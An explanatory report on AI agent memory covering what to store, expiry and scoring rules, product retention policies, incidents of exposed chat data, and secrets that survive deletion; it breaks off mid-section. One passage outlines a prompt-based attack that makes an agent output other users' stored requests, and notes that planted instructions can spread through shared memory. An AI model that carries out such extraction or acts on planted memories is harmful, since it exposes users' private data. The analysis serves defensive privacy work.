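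**Sensitivity** depends on the harm an item could do in another setting, and it is hard to judge one item at a time. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that stores the date of an appointment, then the code used to book it, and then a directory entry showing that the code belongs to a counselling programme. Each record looks harmless, but together they reveal that the user is in counselling.

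The researchers built 288 such cases and tested six memory systems with a small model instructed not to volunteer private facts. During tasks that didn't require the secret, the model revealed all of it in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the system, and in 22.9% when it had the full conversation history. The system with the lowest rate passed on all the details needed to reveal the secret in only 60% of trials. When it did, the model revealed the secret about as often as with the system that had the highest rate. A check on each new item can therefore miss some dangerous combinations, which is another reason to store fewer items.

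Whether an agent should remember something depends partly on who supplied it. Alice can speak for her own preferences, but if she tells her agent about Ben's illness, Ben hasn't agreed to let the agent remember it. Text from a website or tool needs extra caution, since it may be wrong and someone may have written it to manipulate the agent.

An agent has less reason to store information it can fetch again. If an airline's website shows a flight's departure time, a saved copy adds little and may be out of date by the next day. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) recommends prioritizing information that is hard to rediscover, such as verified fixes, over conversation histories.

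A user's request is a good reason to save something, but it may not remain one. In *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot*, Illingworth (2026) describes telling an AI research tool to return only peer-reviewed work. Much of the useful research in the field then began to appear as preprints and company reports, and the tool silently left it out for months.

A reasonable default is to save an item only if it has a use beyond the current task and the agent can't easily get it again. If the item is sensitive, the agent should also ask the user first. If it concerns someone else, the user's permission may not be enough. The agent should save the least detailed version that serves the purpose.

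| Test | Passport number | One-time code | Seat preference | Tool error | Colleague's illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose after this booking | Later international trips | None | Choosing seats on later trips | Avoiding the same failed request | None |
| Expected life | Until the passport expires | Minutes | Years, or until Alice changes her mind | Until the airline changes its system | Unknown |
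| Sensitivity | High | High until it expires | Low, if the reason is left out | Low, once personal details are removed | High |
| Who supplied it | Alice | Her bank | Alice | The booking tool | Alice, about Ben |
| Can the agent get it again? | Yes, by asking Alice | No need; the bank sends a new code each time | Only by asking on every trip | Only by failing again | No need |
| Did Alice ask to keep it? | No | No | In effect, by saying "always" | No | No |
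| **Decision** | Use it and don't save it; offer encrypted storage for later trips | Never save it | Save "prefers an aisle seat" | Save the fix once it has worked | Don't save it; change the booking to one traveller |

The passport number is the hardest item to decide on, because typing it in for every trip is a nuisance. If Alice wants the agent to keep it, it should go into an encrypted store for credentials, separate from the notes that the software places in prompts. The notes only need to record that a passport is on file and when it expires.

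The agent should save Alice's seat preference, but if she explains that she needs the aisle because of a bladder condition, it should leave out the reason. The error message may contain her name and passport number, so the agent can save just the lesson from it, which could be as simple as "this airline wants the day before the month". The agent needs to know only that Ben isn't travelling.

These decisions apply only to the agent's long-term notes. The session log still contains Ben's diagnosis, so the operator has to restrict the agent's search of old sessions or remove such details from the log as well.

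### The case for keeping more

The default above will sometimes discard something useful, because the agent has to predict what will matter and can be wrong. It may have to ask Alice again, and a detail that looked trivial may turn out to explain a problem months later.

In *The bitter lesson for agent memory*, published on the blog of the software vendor Hatchery, Kumar (2026) argues for postponing the decision about what to remember. Kumar reports that an agent searching its own complete event logs outperformed specialised memory systems on the major memory benchmarks, and that the results improved with more capable models. For strong models, distilling the logs into notes as well brought no further gain. This makes sense, because anyone summarising a conversation in advance has to guess what people will later ask, while an agent searching the log already has the question.

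By contrast, the software developer theahura (2026) reports in *Agentics* that giving agents access to transcripts of earlier sessions did not help them on software tasks, as long as they had other sources of context. The finding was unwelcome to theahura, whose company had built a product on the idea that transcripts are valuable.

The two results are compatible if the value of a log depends on what other records survive. After a programming session, most of what matters is in the code and its documentation, but a conversation about someone's plans may leave no other record. The travel agent is closer to the programming case, since the airline and Alice's calendar both have the details of the booking.

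Old records can also do harm when the facts change. *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites an experiment in which an agent that only added to its memory scored 0.21 after the facts were reversed, compared with 0.31 for an agent with no memory.

Debugging is a stronger reason to keep logs, at least for a while. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (November 2026) reports on experiments with its Claude models. In one, which 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026) recounts in detail, Claude played the video game Pokémon Red. It had wrongly noted that a building it used as a landmark was on the east side of a mountain. Relying on this note, it fell back down the same slope three times without reaching the next city. The researchers then ran a "dreaming" process that compared the notes with the session records, which were its only means of checking them.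 The process found and corrected the mistake, and Claude reached the city.

This supports keeping the raw record long enough to check the notes made from it, but it doesn't justify keeping every log indefinitely or letting the agent search all of them during ordinary work.

### The agent with 413 files

The best-known result in Anthropic's report comes from the same game. Two models each played for about 10,000 steps with a folder in which they could save notes. According to 机器之心, the older one, Claude Sonnet 3.7, created a file for every battle, item and character it encountered. It ended up with 413 files in 225 folders and had won one badge, the game's measure of progress. The newer one, Claude Fable 5, had nine files in two folders and a main file with its current goals, and had won four badges. (Lorica includes the main file and counts ten.)

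This doesn't show that fewer files cause better play. Fable 5 is a much more capable model and would probably have played better than Sonnet 3.7 even if neither had kept notes. Isolating the effect of the files would require running the same model several times with different rules for saving, or giving it each of the two folders in turn.

The comparison does illustrate how a large memory can hinder an agent. The game state kept changing, so Sonnet 3.7's detailed notes went out of date and it spent more and more time managing them. Around step 10,000, it started its fourth "main" memory folder. Over the next 17 steps, it created six files and deleted nine without making a move in the game.

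While playing a game, Fable 5 decided what to save by the same test as the travel agent, which was whether it could fetch the information again. It didn't record its money or map position, because the screen showed them on every turn. It saved plans, routes and rules it had tested. For example, after seven failed attempts to catch one creature, it noted that changing the timing of the button presses had worked.

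Another experiment in the report is better evidence about rules for saving, because it changed the rule and kept the model the same. The models answered a series of database questions, learned the correct answer after each one, and could save notes for later questions. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 to record only their failures, both lost most of the improvement from memory. They did better when they could decide what to save. An older model, Sonnet 4.6, needed more guidance. Its score nearly doubled when the researchers told it to read its notes first and test its guesses about what had gone wrong.

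Anthropic currently gives its most capable models only brief guidance. They should save a note when someone asks or when something is clearly worth keeping, and otherwise use their judgement. This advice is reasonable for improving performance, which these experiments measured. But neither the game nor the database questions penalised a model for saving private information, so the results don't show that a model would leave Ben's diagnosis out of its notes.

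## Expiry rules for stored items

A fact worth saving in March may be useless by June, so a memory system also needs rules for removing saved items. Most systems use one of four rules or combine several.

### Time limits, recency, scores and summaries

With a fixed time limit, the software stamps each item with a date, and a scheduled job deletes everything older than, say, 90 days.

Least-recently-used (LRU) removal starts when the store exceeds its space limit. The software deletes the items the agent has gone longest without accessing until the rest fit. Alqithami (2025), in *Forgetful but Faithful*, argues that this order is optimal when the usefulness of items falls exponentially with the time since their last use. That is a fair description of notes on a half-finished task, but a record of an allergy remains useful even if the agent hasn't accessed it for a long time.

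Scoring rules take more than recency into account. In Alqithami's version, called Priority Decay, each item has a score:

importance = α × type + β × recency + γ × frequency

Type is a preset value for the kind of memory, frequency reflects how often the agent has used the item, and α, β and γ are weights. When space runs out, the software deletes the items with the least importance relative to their length.

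Consolidation replaces a group of old items with a summary. The software finds related items by comparing their embeddings, has a language model summarise them, and measures how far the summary's embedding is from those of the originals. If the average distance is small enough, the summary replaces the originals. But the summary may still have lost details, since "allergic to peanuts" and "has a food allergy" have similar embeddings. A summary that repeats a short-lived code may also keep it past the original's time limit, because the code now has a newer date.

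The system can't know which items later tasks will require, either when it saves them or when it deletes them. *Learning What Not to Forget* (2026) trains a scorer to predict which passages an agent will need and keeps those word for word. This method solved fourteen tasks that the rival methods could not, because summaries and recency rules had lost necessary details. *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a similar drawback in earlier experiments, where rules modelled on human forgetting kept the memory small and quick to search but substantially reduced task performance.

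### A one-time code and an allergy

Suppose Alice's travel agent stores two items on the same day. One is a payment code that works for ten minutes, which it should not have saved. The other is her peanut allergy, which it will next need in six months, when it orders her meal for a long flight.

To calculate when a scoring rule would drop them, we need a formula for recency. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes one based on the Weibull distribution, which engineers use to model how long parts last:

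recency = exp(−(t/η)^κ)

Here t is the time since the agent last retrieved the item, η sets how quickly recency fades, and κ sets the shape of the curve. When κ is 1, recency decays exponentially, falling to 37% when t reaches η. With a higher κ, it falls slowly at first and then faster.

In this example, κ is 1 and η is 30 days. Type has a weight of 0.5, recency 0.3 and frequency 0.2, and any item that scores below 0.3 is deleted. The allergy has a type value of 0.9 and the code has a type value of 0.4. Both have a frequency of 0.1.

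Even without recency, the allergy scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.47, which is above the 0.3 threshold, so the system never deletes it. After t days, the code scores 0.22 + 0.3 × exp(−t/30), which drops below 0.3 after 30 × ln(3.75), or about 40 days.

| Rule | Code deleted | Allergy deleted | Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit of one day | After 1 day | After 1 day | Loses the allergy long before the flight |
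| Fixed limit of one year | After 1 year | After 1 year | Keeps a useless code for a year |
| Score | After about 40 days | Never | Keeps a useless code for 40 days |

Different settings would change the size of these mistakes. But even with a type value of zero, the code would last about two days, because every new item starts with full recency.

A better approach is for the agent to give each item its own expiry rule when saving it. The code would expire after ten minutes, while the allergy record would stay until Alice corrects or deletes it. Expiry can also depend on an event. In Alqithami's design, a task's notes lose their importance once the task is complete or cancelled, and the system discards the less valuable notes.

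### When retrieval resets the clock

The formula counts time from an item's last retrieval, so each retrieval resets the count to zero. Suppose Alice's agent searches its memory for payment details every 30 days, and each search also returns the old code. The code's recency never falls below 0.37 and its score never falls below 0.33, so the system keeps it indefinitely. Each search may also raise the code's frequency.

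In Alqithami's implementation of least recently used (LRU) eviction, an item's position is updated whenever the search selects it, even if the item turns out to be useless. A match shows that the item resembles the query, which is weak evidence that the agent still has a reason to keep it.

GitHub's Copilot coding assistant deletes a stored fact or preference that goes unused for 28 days. The timer may reset when Copilot successfully validates and uses the entry. For facts about a software project, validation means checking them against the current code. This should catch facts that have become false, but not true facts that are no longer useful.

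According to *Agentic memory retention*, from the open-source search engine OpenSearch, the age of a long-term memory is counted from the last change to its content, so reading it doesn't extend its life. But each new message in a session restarts the expiry period for the whole session, including earlier messages. If Alice keeps using one chat for all her deliveries, a door code from the first day will still be stored a year later.

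Operators can keep retrieval and new messages from postponing an item's deletion indefinitely by setting a maximum age that neither can extend. For working data, that age should be counted from the end of the task at the latest.

### Irrelevant items and items without a purpose

A system may remove an item because it would spoil an answer or because the operator no longer has a reason to hold it.

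*What Should an Agent Forget?* (Li and Li, 2026) addresses only how forgetting affects answers. In its example, Mira has changed jobs from Acme to Beryl. The system leaves Acme out of the evidence it gives the model when someone asks where Mira works, but includes it when someone asks about Mira's previous job. On 100 questions about changing facts, one model answered 74% correctly with this method and 51% when outdated facts remained active. The archive keeps every observation, so the method suppresses outdated facts rather than deleting them.

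It would suit Alice's previous address, if she wants the agent to remember where she used to live, but not the payment code, which no longer has a purpose. The operator has to delete every copy of the code, including any outside the agent's memory.

The two kinds of removal therefore need separate settings. A low relevance score can justify moving an item to an archive, where the agent can still recover it. An item whose purpose has ended should be deleted, however high its score. If the software used a single "expired" label for both, it would either delete the allergy after six months without use or archive the payment code.

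### The Forgetful but Faithful experiments

Alqithami compared six rules in a simulation: first-in-first-out (FIFO, which deletes the oldest item), least recently used (LRU), Priority Decay, summarising, random deletion, and a hybrid that combined age, summaries, importance and privacy. Each run had 15 agents with different personalities and five kinds of scenario, including social gatherings, group projects and crises. The memory budgets were 2,000, 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Alqithami ran each combination of rule and budget ten times, for a total of 300 runs.

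The overall score gave 25% each to coherence and completed goals, 20% to correct statements about people, and 15% each to privacy and cost. These are the averages, where 1 is the best possible score:

| Rule | Overall | Coherence | Goals | Social recall | Privacy | Cost efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random deletion | 0.635 | 0.667 | 0.078 | 1.000 | 0.722 | 0.935 |
| FIFO | 0.602 | 0.529 | 0.061 | 1.000 | 0.752 | 0.941 |
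| Priority Decay | 0.601 | 0.604 | 0.071 | 0.990 | 0.737 | 0.825 |
| LRU | 0.590 | 0.501 | 0.058 | 1.000 | 0.780 | 0.887 |
| Hybrid | 0.589 | 0.590 | 0.069 | 0.999 | 0.768 | 0.730 |

The paper's abstract ranks the hybrid first, with an overall score of about 0.911, but the results rank it last of the five. Applying the stated weights to the individual scores gives 0.589 instead. The table also has no row for summarising alone.

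Random deletion's win is weak evidence for using it, because even with the best rule, the agents achieved less than 8% of their goals. The social recall score also counted only the statements an agent made, so an agent that had forgotten Alice's allergy and never mentioned it would not lose points.

Alqithami suggests that Priority Decay and the hybrid would rise in the ranking if it gave more weight to goals and less to cost. On these averages, they could overtake FIFO and LRU, but not random deletion, which beat them on both goals and coherence.

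The privacy scores did not differ significantly between the rules (p = 0.485, meaning that chance alone would often produce differences this large). *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* nevertheless cites the benchmark as evidence that rules such as Priority Decay actively preserve privacy. The experiment can't show this, especially because it had no comparison group that kept everything.

The size of the budget made little difference. Alqithami attributes this to the limited number of memories that enter the prompt at a time, however many the agent stores.

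The simulation leaves much of the problem untested. Its social facts were mostly stable and came up repeatedly, which made them hard to lose, while a real user might mention an allergy once and not again for months. The conversations were mainly in English, and language models judged their coherence. The scores also don't cover copies in backups or outside logs, so a rule could score well on privacy even if the operator still held everything the rule had removed.

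### Settings and deletion periods in real products

OpenSearch's memory feature, which is still experimental, keeps everything by default. An administrator has to turn on retention limits and set a maximum age, a maximum number of items, or both. History records can be limited only by number, so a store with little traffic could keep them for years. The deletion job normally runs once a day, and expired items still appear in searches until it runs. An administrator can "pin" a long-term memory, such as the one recording Alice's allergy, to exempt it from the limits.

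Consumer chatbots mostly let users decide when to delete their chats. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* states that ordinary chats, including archived ones, stay until the user deletes them or a workspace's retention policy removes them. The 30-day period that companies often quote begins only when someone deletes a chat.

For a one-off task, a temporary chat is closer to a real expiry rule. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* explains that such a chat can use existing memories if the user allows it, but can't create or change any. The chat stays out of the chat history, and OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety. If the user saves the chat, it becomes an ordinary one, which ChatGPT may use for memory.

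The retention periods for Claude come from two Anthropic pages, *How long do you store my data?* for consumer plans and its equivalent for commercial products.

| Data | Stated period | What can last longer |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot memory | 28 days without use | Entries that Copilot keeps validating and using |
| Deleted ChatGPT chat | Up to 30 days | Data no longer linked to the account; data needed for security or legal reasons, such as a court order; files saved separately |
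| ChatGPT temporary chat | Up to 30 days | Data that a custom GPT has sent to another company |
| Deleted Claude chat, consumer plans | Up to 30 days | Chats flagged for breaking the rules (2 years) and their safety scores (7 years); feedback (5 years); data needed for legal reasons or disputes |
| Claude incognito chat, commercial products | Up to 30 days | Flagged chats |

If a consumer allows Anthropic to train on their chats, the company may also keep de-identified data for up to five years. Deleting a chat keeps it out of future training, but does not remove it from training already in progress or from finished models.

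GitHub's 28-day expiry rule can also apply to a memory that a user has asked the agent to forget. According to the documentation for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, such a request only "downvotes" a memory stored in the cloud. To delete it permanently, the user has to go to GitHub's settings.

OpenAI says it keeps logs of saved memories for up to 30 days after the user deletes them. It gives the same period for deleting what ChatGPT has learned from past chats once the user turns off "Reference chat history". A saved memory has no expiry date, so it can last much longer than 30 days after the user deletes the chat it came from. *One tap deletes a chatbot conversation* (Rojas, November 2026) reports that a ChatGPT memory summary can survive for 30 days after the user deletes the chat behind it. Its headline attributes this claim to OpenAI's help pages, but the claim does not appear there.

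## Incidents in which AI systems exposed retained data

An expiry rule protects people only if it removes their data before someone else gets access to it. In recent years, several AI services have exposed chats, emails or code that they or their suppliers were storing, for three main reasons. Some systems kept data after its owner had withdrawn it or asked them not to store it. Others gave the wrong person or program access to stored data. In the remaining cases, users published their own chats through a sharing control they misunderstood.

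Most of the incidents involved chat logs, search caches and cloud storage rather than an agent's long-term memory. But copies of an agent's memory also end up in similar logs, caches and cloud storage.

### Withdrawn code in Copilot's answers

Programmers use GitHub to store and share code in projects called repositories, which can be public or private. In 2024 the security company Lasso found that Microsoft's Copilot could reproduce code from repositories that were no longer public.

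Lasso's *Wayback Copilot* (2025) describes an investigation that began with an August 2024 LinkedIn post claiming that OpenAI was training on private repositories and exposing their contents. Lasso found that the repository in question had once been public. GitHub now returned a "not found" error for it, but Microsoft's search engine, Bing, still listed its pages. ChatGPT, which used Bing to search the web, could only make up plausible contents based on the repository's name.

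Lasso searched Bing for its own repositories and found one that had briefly been public by mistake. ChatGPT sometimes confirmed that the repository existed, but Copilot returned its contents. Lasso concluded that Copilot was reading from Bing's cache, which held copies of web pages. If so, the code was in a search system rather than in a model's weights, and Microsoft could remove it by deleting the cached pages.

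To measure the problem, Lasso took a list of organisations' repositories that had been public at any time in 2024. It requested each from GitHub and treated a "not found" error as a sign that the repository was now private or deleted. It then searched Bing for the missing repositories, extracted any cached pages and scanned them for secrets.

Lasso recovered material from 20,580 repositories belonging to 16,290 organisations. The material included more than 300 keys, tokens and other secrets for services such as GitHub, Google Cloud and OpenAI. It also included the names of more than 100 internal software packages. An attacker who knows such a name can publish a malicious package under it, which the company's software may then install instead of the real one.

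The total probably overstates the number of accidental exposures, since some owners will have published a repository deliberately and taken it down later. It also comes from Bing's cache, not from asking Copilot about every repository. TechCrunch's *Thousands of exposed GitHub repositories, now private, can still be accessed* (2025) reports that Amazon, one of the named companies, said the issue did not affect it. Lasso removed its references to Amazon's cloud business on legal advice but stood by the research.

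Lasso (2025) said in a press release that some of the credentials allowed unauthorised access to company systems, but it didn't describe any attacker using them.

Lasso told Microsoft in November 2024. Microsoft rated the issue "low severity" and considered the caching acceptable, but within two weeks it removed the links to cached pages from Bing and blocked the web address that served them. (TechCrunch dates the removal of the links to December 2024, while Lasso's press release puts the restriction in January 2025.)

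Microsoft's fix stopped people from opening the cached pages but did not remove Copilot's access to them. In January 2025, Lasso tested Copilot on a repository that was no longer on GitHub. The repository had contained a tool for bypassing the safety restrictions on Microsoft's own AI services, and Microsoft had taken legal action against the group behind it. Copilot still returned the code.

The owners had already withdrawn their repositories, but Bing still held cached copies of the pages. Bing could have prevented the exposure through Copilot by deleting each cached page once GitHub returned an error for the original. Checking access only when Bing saved a page would not have helped, because the page was still public. The software would have had to check again before each answer. Neither deletion nor repeated checks protect a key that someone copied while the repository was public, so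 Lasso advised the affected organisations to revoke or replace their keys.

An agent can make the same mistake on a smaller scale. If it saves a summary of a shared document, the summary will remain after the owner stops sharing the document, unless the software checks the source again.

### Prompts from customers who had opted out of storage

In November 2026 the US security company Dragos identified MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, as the source of another exposure. MiniMax's cloud systems had exposed confidential data from users, including some who had opted out of data storage. The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), which cites Reuters, reports that unidentified parties accessed the data. Another company, Atlas Cloud, warned that any sensitive information sent to MiniMax should count as exposed.

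Dragos tested AI services with canaries, which are invented secrets planted in data so that a tester can see where they turn up. The security newsletter BagheeraAltered (2026) summarises the study in *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them*. Between July and November, Dragos sent widely used services about two million prompts containing unique web addresses and login credentials for Amazon's cloud. Outsiders opened the addresses and used the credentials. Dragos reported evidence that attackers had broken into some providers, and that companies reselling access to models had read customers' prompts without authorisation.

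Someone read the prompts and acted on them, which is stronger evidence of danger than the discovery of an unprotected database. The planted secrets were fake, but a real customer's password could have reached the same people.

A triggered canary doesn't show how long a provider kept the prompt, or whether someone took it from storage or read it in transit. If MiniMax had never stored the opted-out prompts, nobody could have taken them from its storage, but a reseller could still read prompts as they arrive. Users can protect secrets from a dishonest intermediary only by keeping the secrets out of their prompts or avoiding the intermediary.

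### Chat histories in open storage

In several other cases, a service stored its users' conversations without restricting access to them. One was 302.ai, which gives customers access to other companies' models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports that the news site Cybernews found 302.ai's files in a cloud storage folder that anyone could open.

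Chat & Ask AI, a mobile app that relies on other companies' models, stored its data on Google's Firebase platform. A wrong setting let almost anyone register as an authenticated user and read the database. According to 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users' Private Conversations*, a security researcher called Harry found that each user's file held a complete chat history with timestamps, the name the user had given the chatbot and the model they had chosen.

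Bondu makes a toy that talks to children. According to the OECD's *AI Toy Company Exposes 50,000 Children's Chat Logs Due to Security Flaw* (2026), anyone with a Gmail account could access the company's web portal.

| Service | What was open | Known access by outsiders | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 302.ai, October 2026 | 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs, some with home addresses and dates of birth | Cybernews; it found no sign of malicious access | Data taken offline after Cybernews contacted the company |
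| Chat & Ask AI, January 2026 | 300 million messages from more than 25 million users | Harry, who extracted a sample of a million messages from 60,000 users | Fixed within hours of the report |
| Bondu, January 2026 | More than 50,000 children's chat logs, with personal details | Security researchers | Vulnerability closed |

The lack of evidence that criminals took the data is only weak evidence that they didn't. Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users* points out that the database may have been open for a long time before Harry reported it, and that copying is hard to detect afterwards. Harry also scanned 200 other iPhone apps and found the same flaw in 103 of them.

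Earlier deletion would have made these leaks smaller without preventing them. If Chat & Ask AI had deleted every conversation after 30 days, an intruder would have found a month of messages instead of each user's complete history, but a question about an illness asked the week before would still have been exposed. Only access control could have protected recent chats, which the app had to keep so that users could continue them.

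302.ai had a weaker reason to keep the text of prompts and replies, which its logs recorded alongside the model used, the time and the cost. A company that passes requests on to other providers needs the cost for billing, but it can usually send an invoice without the text. Some customers may have wanted a chat history, but the company could have stored the text only for them.

302.ai's logs also included conversations with people who were not its customers. Cybernews found some from a sex doll manufacturer's customer-support chatbot. Someone who wrote to that chatbot may never have heard of 302.ai, and so may not have known to send it a deletion request. The manufacturer would have had to forward any request it received.

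### Confidential emails in Copilot Chat

Microsoft 365 lets an organisation label an email "Confidential" and set a rule that stops its built-in AI assistant, Copilot, from using emails with that label. In early 2026 the rule failed for the Sent Items and Drafts folders, and Copilot Chat read and summarised labelled emails in them.

According to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), customers reported the problem on 21 January, and Microsoft attributed it to a "code issue" in a notice on 3 February. Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February. The problem also affected the site's own organisation, but the author did not notice until a reader mentioned it. When the author tested a labelled email about an invented "Project Bunny", Copilot replied that it had found a reference but couldn't disclose the contents, as the rule was meant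 to ensure.

A Microsoft spokesperson told ITPro that the fault gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorised to see (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*). Copilot had returned emails to the people who wrote them. On that account, Copilot processed emails it should not have but did not show them to the wrong person, so the incident was much less serious than an open database. It still broke a promise to the organisations that had set the rule. People can also easily paste a summary into another document, which may not carry the original label.

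People keep sent emails as a record of what they told others, and unfinished drafts are still in use, so deleting them earlier isn't a sensible remedy. The organisation wanted to keep the emails but prevent Copilot from accessing them, which only access control can do. Office365ITPros remarked that confidential messages naturally end up in Sent Items, so Microsoft could easily have tested that folder before release.

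In March 2023, a caching error in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's chats. Users who had deleted old chats would have had fewer titles to expose, but only a correct check of whose data the cache was returning would have kept the remaining titles private.

### Shared chats in search results

Some users made their chats public without realising it. ChatGPT's share button copies the conversation to a web page at an address that nobody is likely to guess. In 2025 the share dialog also had a checkbox, unticked by default, labelled "Make this chat discoverable". A line underneath explained that ticking it allowed the chat to appear in web searches.

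The magazine Fast Company searched Google and found nearly 4,500 ChatGPT conversations, according to The Washington Times (2025). Nolan (2026), in *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot*, gives a later estimate of almost 100,000. Morris (2025), in *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google*, reports that the chats Fast Company found did not directly identify users, but several contained details that could help someone work out who they were.

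OpenAI at first considered the label "sufficiently clear", and some commentators were baffled that anyone could misread it. Willison (2025), in *The ChatGPT sharing dialog*, argues that the confusion was reasonable. To make an informed choice, users had to understand that a page can be open to anyone with the link without appearing in search engines, and that ticking the box would allow it to appear there. Many people also click through dialogs without reading them. Hardly anyone who wants to send a chat to a friend also wants it on Google, so a user could reasonably assume that the box meant something else.

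Clearer wording may not be enough to stop people from sharing embarrassing conversations publicly. Users of Meta's AI app posted such conversations to its public feed, even though the equivalent dialog said that anyone would be able to see them. Willison considers that dialog easy to understand, but Meta may have improved its text after the first reports.

OpenAI removed the checkbox at the end of July 2025 and worked with search engines to remove the chats. The chats soon disappeared from Google, but Bing and DuckDuckGo were still showing them at the time, according to APH Networks' *After Backlash, ChatGPT Removes Option to Have Private Chats Indexed by Google*, which reproduces a PCMag report.

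Nolan (2025) reported in *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot* that by August 2025, search engines had also indexed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, xAI's chatbot. The conversations included medical and psychological questions.

In July 2026, Reddit users discovered that a Google search phrase brought up a long list of shared Claude chats. Some reportedly contained names, addresses and cryptocurrency wallet keys. Anthropic replied that it doesn't give search engines a list of shared chats, and that nobody can find a link unless the user shares it. But a search engine can discover a page when someone posts its link on a public website, so a hard-to-guess link offers limited protection.

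The chats then disappeared from Google's results for that phrase, but when Nolan checked, many of the pages were still online. This was suppression again, and anyone who had saved the link to a page containing a wallet key could still read the key. The wallet's owner would need to move the money as well as delete the page.

Expiring links would have prevented some of this exposure. A page created to show a friend a recipe has usually served its purpose within days, so a service could delete it after a week unless the user chose to keep it longer. But a search engine can index the page within that week and may keep its own copy. A service would protect users more directly by telling search engines not to list shared pages and by offering publication as a separate feature for the few people who want it.

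Users can also delete old links themselves, one at a time or all at once, under the data controls in ChatGPT's settings.

### Weaknesses found in tests

Researchers have also found flaws that could expose retained data but have no known victims. In October 2026 the security firm Parameter Labs reported one that let attackers target users through ChatGPT's shared links. According to InternetUA's *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання* (2026), an attacker could share a chat containing a chart and send the link to a victim. When the victim opened it, ChatGPT's website would load a library for displaying mathematics, which did not check its input properly. The attacker's code could then run in the victim's logged-in session, copy their private messages and send them to another server.

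OpenAI rated the flaw critical and fixed it on 26 October, eight days after the report. Parameter Labs had tested the flaw only on its own accounts. A victim with a short chat history would have had less data exposed, but again only the fix could have protected the chats that remained.

An attacker may also be able to extract an agent's memory just by talking to it, as Wang and colleagues demonstrated in *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025). Some agents save earlier requests with their solutions. When a new request arrives, they retrieve similar ones and put them in the prompt as examples. If all users share this memory, the examples can contain other people's private details.

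The attacker asks the agent to output its examples in a way that fits how the agent normally works. A shopping agent, for instance, might be asked to type them into a search box. The attacker doesn't need to break into the database, because the agent retrieves the records itself. Deleting old requests reduces what an attacker can collect, but separating users' memories prevents an attacker from collecting other users' requests. The experiments used research agents, so they show that the attack is possible, but not how often it would succeed against commercial products.

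The same problem arises when one person's agent talks to several people. Alice's agent might learn something in a private conversation with her and repeat it in a group chat. Ding and colleagues point out that filtering the current prompt doesn't fix these failures, because they come from what the agent has stored.

Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, proposes a rule for deciding which memories may enter the prompt. Each memory carries a list of the people who were present when the agent recorded it, called its audience. The software may use memory F in conversation C only if

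V(C) ⊆ Aud(F)

where V(C) is the set of people who can see the current conversation and Aud(F) is the memory's audience. In other words, everyone in the conversation must already have been present when the agent recorded the memory. If the software can't tell who is present, it uses only public memories.

Suppose Alice's agent has memories from three conversations, one with Alice alone, one with Alice and Ben, and one with Alice, Ben and their colleague Carla. The rule gives these results:

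| Who is in the conversation now | Memory from Alice alone | Memory from Alice and Ben | Memory from all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Alice and Ben | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| Alice, Ben and Carla | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |
| Unknown | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

The rule applies before the model reads anything, so it doesn't depend on the model's discretion. It also limits how far planted text can spread. If Ben plants a false instruction in the agent's memory, it can still mislead Alice and Ben, but it can't enter a conversation that includes Carla.

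In 79 invented scenarios, Liu's system followed its audience rule and never put a forbidden memory into the prompt. The comparison system had no such rule, so it let in the forbidden memories by definition. The tests didn't measure how well the rule would withstand real attackers, and they assumed that the messaging service correctly reports who is present.

The rule sometimes blocks harmless information. If Alice tells Ben and Carla the same news in separate conversations, the agent can't use either memory when all three are together, although everyone already knows it. Liu accepts this because working out who knows what would require the software to interpret the memories' contents, and it could get that wrong.

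Part of Liu's system stores facts in a graph and writes a summary of the facts about each person or thing. These summaries are harder to handle because they can combine facts from several conversations without recording where each fact came from. The software can't check the facts one by one, so it withholds the whole summary from everyone except the agent's owner.

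## Summaries and facts derived from deleted messages

Information is also hard to delete from a summary that doesn't record its sources. If Alice deletes her message with the door code, the agent can still repeat the code whenever a fact, daily summary or profile entry it wrote from that message enters a prompt.

*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers gave an agent an invented secret, had the software build a summary, and then deleted the original message. A second agent went through the same steps without receiving the secret, so it could only have guessed. When asked directly, the first agent revealed the deleted secret in about two thirds of cases, and the second never did. The summary was just the stored messages joined word for word, so the result shows how readily the model repeats a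 secret in its prompt, not how often real summaries retain one.

The secret can also survive without a complete copy. A search for "74200" would miss two notes, one saying that Alice's code starts with 742 and the other saying that it ends in two zeros. In another test, the software kept the three parts of a secret in separate records, along with a public rule for combining them. Three models put the secret back together in 62% to 99% of cases.

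### What summarising removes

Real summaries leave things out, which can protect a secret. In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well this protects secrets and how it affects deletion. They planted three canaries in each of 500 chat histories from LongMemEval, a test of long-term memory. The canaries were random codes, such as XQ7-VIOLET-3829, each of which the user called a private session token.

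The memory stored the histories in one of three ways. It kept the user's messages unchanged, extracted key personal facts, or reduced each session to a single sentence. The researchers then measured usefulness and leakage:

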